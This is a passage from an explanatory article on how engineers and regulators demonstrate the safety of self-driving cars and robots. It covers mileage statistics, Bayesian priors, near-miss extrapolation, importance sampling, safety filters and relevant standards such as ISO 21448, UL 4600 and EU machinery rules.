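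The number of miles needed also depends on the human death rate used for comparison. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, which would reduce the required distance from 275 million miles to 224 million. Both this rate and the earlier one cover the whole country, including motorways and motorcycles, whereas Waymo has mostly driven on city streets. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone.

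It takes fewer miles to show that a car is safer than human drivers if it is much safer than if it is slightly safer. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is a fifth of the 2013 human rate. After about 580 million miles, it would have an 87 per cent chance of having had at most two deaths, few enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below the human one. At nearly 4 million miles a week, Waymo, the largest fleet, would reach that distance around the end of 2027, so deaths are no longer too rare for it to measure.

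However, Understanding Robots points out that regulators would like to know a new company's cars are safe before allowing a large service, but only a large service can supply the data to show this. Tens of millions of miles on a private track would reveal little, because public roads are far less predictable.

### When the software changes

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same, but developers keep changing the software. Waymo combines all its releases in its crash statistics because dividing the miles among them would make the results less certain. A good average over those releases is little evidence against a new fault, such as the one an update introduced around stopped school buses.

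How long it takes to judge a new release by its own crash record depends on the kind of harm. In 4 million miles, Waymo would have about three injury crashes at its usual rate and 15 at the human rate, so if an update made the cars as dangerous as average drivers, the change should show up within a week or two. Showing that one release meets the human death rate would take more than a year, even without a death, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then. Counting injury crashes and deaths would not reveal a fault that seldom injures anyone, such as entering a closed lane.

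Researchers disagree about how much miles driven with old software count as evidence for new software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says it is probably infeasible to carry reliability evidence from one version of a learned component to the next, because nobody can explain what has changed inside it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that do carry evidence over, provided the developer can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. It also describes staged release, in which a company runs a limited service first and expands it as the evidence grows.

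*Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that Waymo applies before a safety-relevant update, a new service area or a new vehicle. An outsider judging a release on the day it appears therefore depends more on the company's tests and reasoning than on its mileage.

### Counting what engineers already know

The RAND calculation uses no information about the car except its mileage. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) also includes what engineers had reason to believe before the road test. Its method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from a limited statement of that belief and makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with it.

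In a simple version, engineers are 90 per cent sure that their car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human one. The pessimistic reading of the other 10 per cent is that the car is only just worse than people, since such a car would be the hardest to expose. Let x be the number of deaths that human drivers would have over the test distance. If the test passes without a death, the odds that the car is worse than people become

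(0.1 ÷ 0.9) × e^(−0.9x)

These odds reach 5 to 95 when x is 0.83, which corresponds to about 76 million miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives a similar example in which 69 million death-free miles are enough, instead of 275 million.

The saving depends on how confident the engineers are at the start. If they are only 50 per cent sure, the same calculation requires 300 million miles, more than the rule of three does. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by a safety researcher in December 2025, argues that starting from prior confidence is realistic, since nobody would develop a car without abundant precautions. But someone has to justify the 90 per cent. For an end-to-end network, the justification would mostly be more test results, whereas an independently checked safety filter gives another reason for confidence.

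In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the assessor doubts that a car's performance over one mile is independent of its performance over the next. A thousand miles on the same sunny road provide much less information than a thousand miles in varied places and weather.

### Near misses

Near misses are more common than crashes, so researchers can measure them sooner. One measure is post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Researchers can fit a curve to the shortest intervals and extend it to zero, where the two collide, as He and colleagues describe.

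Suppose a fleet records 1,000 intervals below 2 seconds per million miles, 100 below 1.5 seconds, 10 below 1 second and one below half a second. The count falls tenfold each time the threshold drops by half a second. If that pattern continues down to zero, where a crash occurs, the fleet will have one crash per 10 million miles. Its operator could make this estimate after a few million miles, before the fleet has had any crashes.

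The extrapolation works only if crashes arise in the same way as near misses. A car that keeps a good distance from everything it detects may have few close encounters, and so a curve that looks excellent, yet still hit a person it fails to detect. He and colleagues accept that real data often don't meet the method's mathematical assumptions either.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The study is good evidence that the software can avoid crashes caused by human mistakes, but by design it leaves out mistakes that only a machine would make, such as driving between cones into a closed lane.

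### Testing the dangerous cases more often

*Importance sampling* means running dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in real life, then correcting the estimate for the difference. Suppose the car in front brakes violently in one of every 10,000 encounters, and a self-driving car crashes in 1 per cent of those cases and in no others, so its true crash rate is one in a million encounters. Estimating that rate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 crashes, so a simulator that copied ordinary traffic would need 96 million runs.

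If the tester makes the front car brake violently in half of the runs, one run in 200 ends in a crash, and 96 crashes take only 19,200 runs. The tester must then give each crash a smaller weight:

weight = real frequency ÷ test frequency = 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002

estimated crash rate = (96 ÷ 19,200) × 0.0002 = 1 in a million

The answer is the same with a 5,000th of the runs. However, it depends on two assumptions:

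- **A faithful simulator.** If the real car's brakes respond more slowly than the simulated ones, the real crash rate is higher.
- **A known scenario distribution.** If violent braking really happens once in 5,000 encounters, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and no number of extra runs would reveal the error.

The tester must also know which situations to test. Suppose the car has another fault that makes it crash in one of every 100,000 ordinary encounters. This fault is ten times as dangerous as the braking fault, but the 9,600 ordinary runs have only about a 9 per cent chance of exposing it.

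Software can help with the search. DNV, a company that assesses the safety of ships and industrial systems, describes one method in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. A simple statistical model uses each test result to estimate where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions seems to lie. The program then concentrates its tests near that boundary, but still samples some conditions at their ordinary frequencies in case the model is wrong. It weights the results and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate. DNV reports tighter bounds than random testing gave for a simulated car and a simulated drone.

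In another approach, an adversary learns to control the environment so that failures occur more often. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal without touching moving lava. The agent failed about four times in 1,000. Random testing took an average of 19,306 episodes to converge on that rate, while testing with the adversary took 552. The method requires a simulator that testers can adjust and a correct account of how the environment normally behaves. The programmer sets that behaviour in a grid world, but someone has to measure it for traffic.

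### A proven limit on the remaining risk

He et al. think proving a robot safe in every possible situation is impractical and simulated tests alone are too unreliable. They propose *provable probabilistic safety*, which means proving that the failure rate is below a chosen threshold, then lowering the threshold as the system improves.

Their plan divides all scenarios into two groups. In a region called Ω, engineers prove mathematically that the robot never fails. Outside Ω they run simulations and must show that

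measured failure rate + sampling error + robot error + environment error < threshold

Sampling error comes from running a limited number of tests. Robot error is the change in the failure rate caused by differences between the real robot and the simulated one, and environment error is the change caused by differences between their surroundings. A proof needs an upper limit on each of these errors.

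More simulation reduces only the sampling error. Suppose the threshold is one failure per million scenarios and the robot completes six million simulated scenarios without a failure. By the rule of three, the sampling error is at most half a failure per million, which leaves the other half for the two remaining errors. If real homes contain a dangerous situation that the simulator lacks, and the robot fails in it once in every million scenarios, the robot is over the threshold. To rule this out, the developer would have to know that the simulator omits almost nothing on which the robot fails. This is the same missing-mass problem, in the simulator instead of the training data.

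He and colleagues acknowledge most of this difficulty. They write that real scenario distributions are irregular and have so many variables that the gap between them and a simulated distribution is hard to measure. They suggest generative models and comparisons with real recordings, but the paper is a plan and does not apply the full method to a working robot. Ω is also hard to enlarge, because the computation needed for proofs grows rapidly with the number of variables, and simplifying the problem can leave out some of the rare cases.

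Choosing the threshold is a separate problem. In a survey cited by He and colleagues, half of the respondents would accept a particular crash rate for self-driving cars. No proof can settle their disagreement with the other half.

### What a written constraint adds

An explicit constraint lets engineers check part of the argument by analysis. For the delivery robot and the wall, algebra gave the stopping distance, so engineers need data only about the brakes, reaction time and distance sensor. These are much easier to collect than collision data. The robot measures its braking every time it stops, so 30,000 stops without a shortfall would show that its brakes fall short less than once in 10,000 stops.

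A safety filter can also make a very low rate of dangerous movements easier to demonstrate, because the policy and the filter can be tested separately. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 hours, and the filter fails to block one in 1,000 of them. The robot then makes an unblocked dangerous movement once in a million hours. Demonstrating that rate directly would take three million hours of operation without an unblocked dangerous movement. Testing the two parts separately would take about 3,000 hours of monitoring the policy's proposals and 3,000 staged tests of the filter.

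This multiplication is valid only if the filter works as well on the policy's errors in real use as it does in the staged tests. If both rely on the same camera network, both will miss any object that the network misses. If the filter then fails on one in ten of the policy's real errors, dangerous movements will occur once in 10,000 hours, 100 times as often as calculated. A filter with its own sensor therefore adds much more to the evidence of safety than one that shares the policy's perception.

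Evidence from analysis also survives retraining better than evidence from mileage. If a developer retrains the policy but leaves the filter and its sensors unchanged, the proof about the filter still holds. The developer still has to check how often the new policy relies on the filter and whether it leads the robot into conditions that the proof did not assume. When an end-to-end network is retrained, no part of the evidence from its old mileage clearly still applies.

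The safe set itself needs testing. DNV warns that engineers often calculate such sets from simplified models, so a region calculated to be safe may contain hidden failures. In its car example, the failures lay close to the edge of the calculated set, so the constraint shows testers where to concentrate their tests.

### What rules and standards ask for

Two widely used standards leave the choice of method to the developer. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a car's driving functions work as designed but the design cannot cope with the situation. The developer must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and argue that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. UL 4600, an American standard whose drafting Philip Koopman led, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. It does not set a maximum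 crash rate. A developer could use a geometric constraint as evidence under either standard, but neither requires one.

Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a release is ready, and presents its crash statistics as a later check on that decision. This order makes sense because the decision has to be made before the release has driven enough miles to produce those statistics. But one weak assumption can undermine a safety case, and outsiders can judge it only if they can read the evidence.

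In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. Current standards do not specify how an automated system must drive, although NHTSA is drafting some that will. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types because published mileage is lacking. This allows it to include every company, but it cannot show how often their cars crash. David Harkey, president of the IIHS, considers current data collection inadequate for monitoring a large expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

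States can add their own requirements. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo asked California's utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan when it expanded the conditions in which its cars operate.

UN Regulation 157, from 2020, sets an explicit geometric limit for systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. At low speeds, the car must keep a minimum distance from the vehicle in front. At 50 km/h this is 1.5 seconds, or about 21 metres, which is about half the 41 metres that Mobileye's formula gives with Intel's suggested values. The regulation leaves the choice of software to the manufacturer, so a network that had learned to keep the distance could also comply.

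The EU's Machinery Regulation, which was adopted in 2023 and applies from January 2027, comes closest to requiring a written boundary for robots. A machine whose control system has what the regulation calls self-evolving behaviour must not act outside its defined task and movement space. A workspace limit in a safety filter is the obvious way to comply. The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. It is less clear how far this wording covers a network that stops learning before the machine is sold. Manufacturers can avoid the question by using a conventional component for the safety function and the network only for the task.
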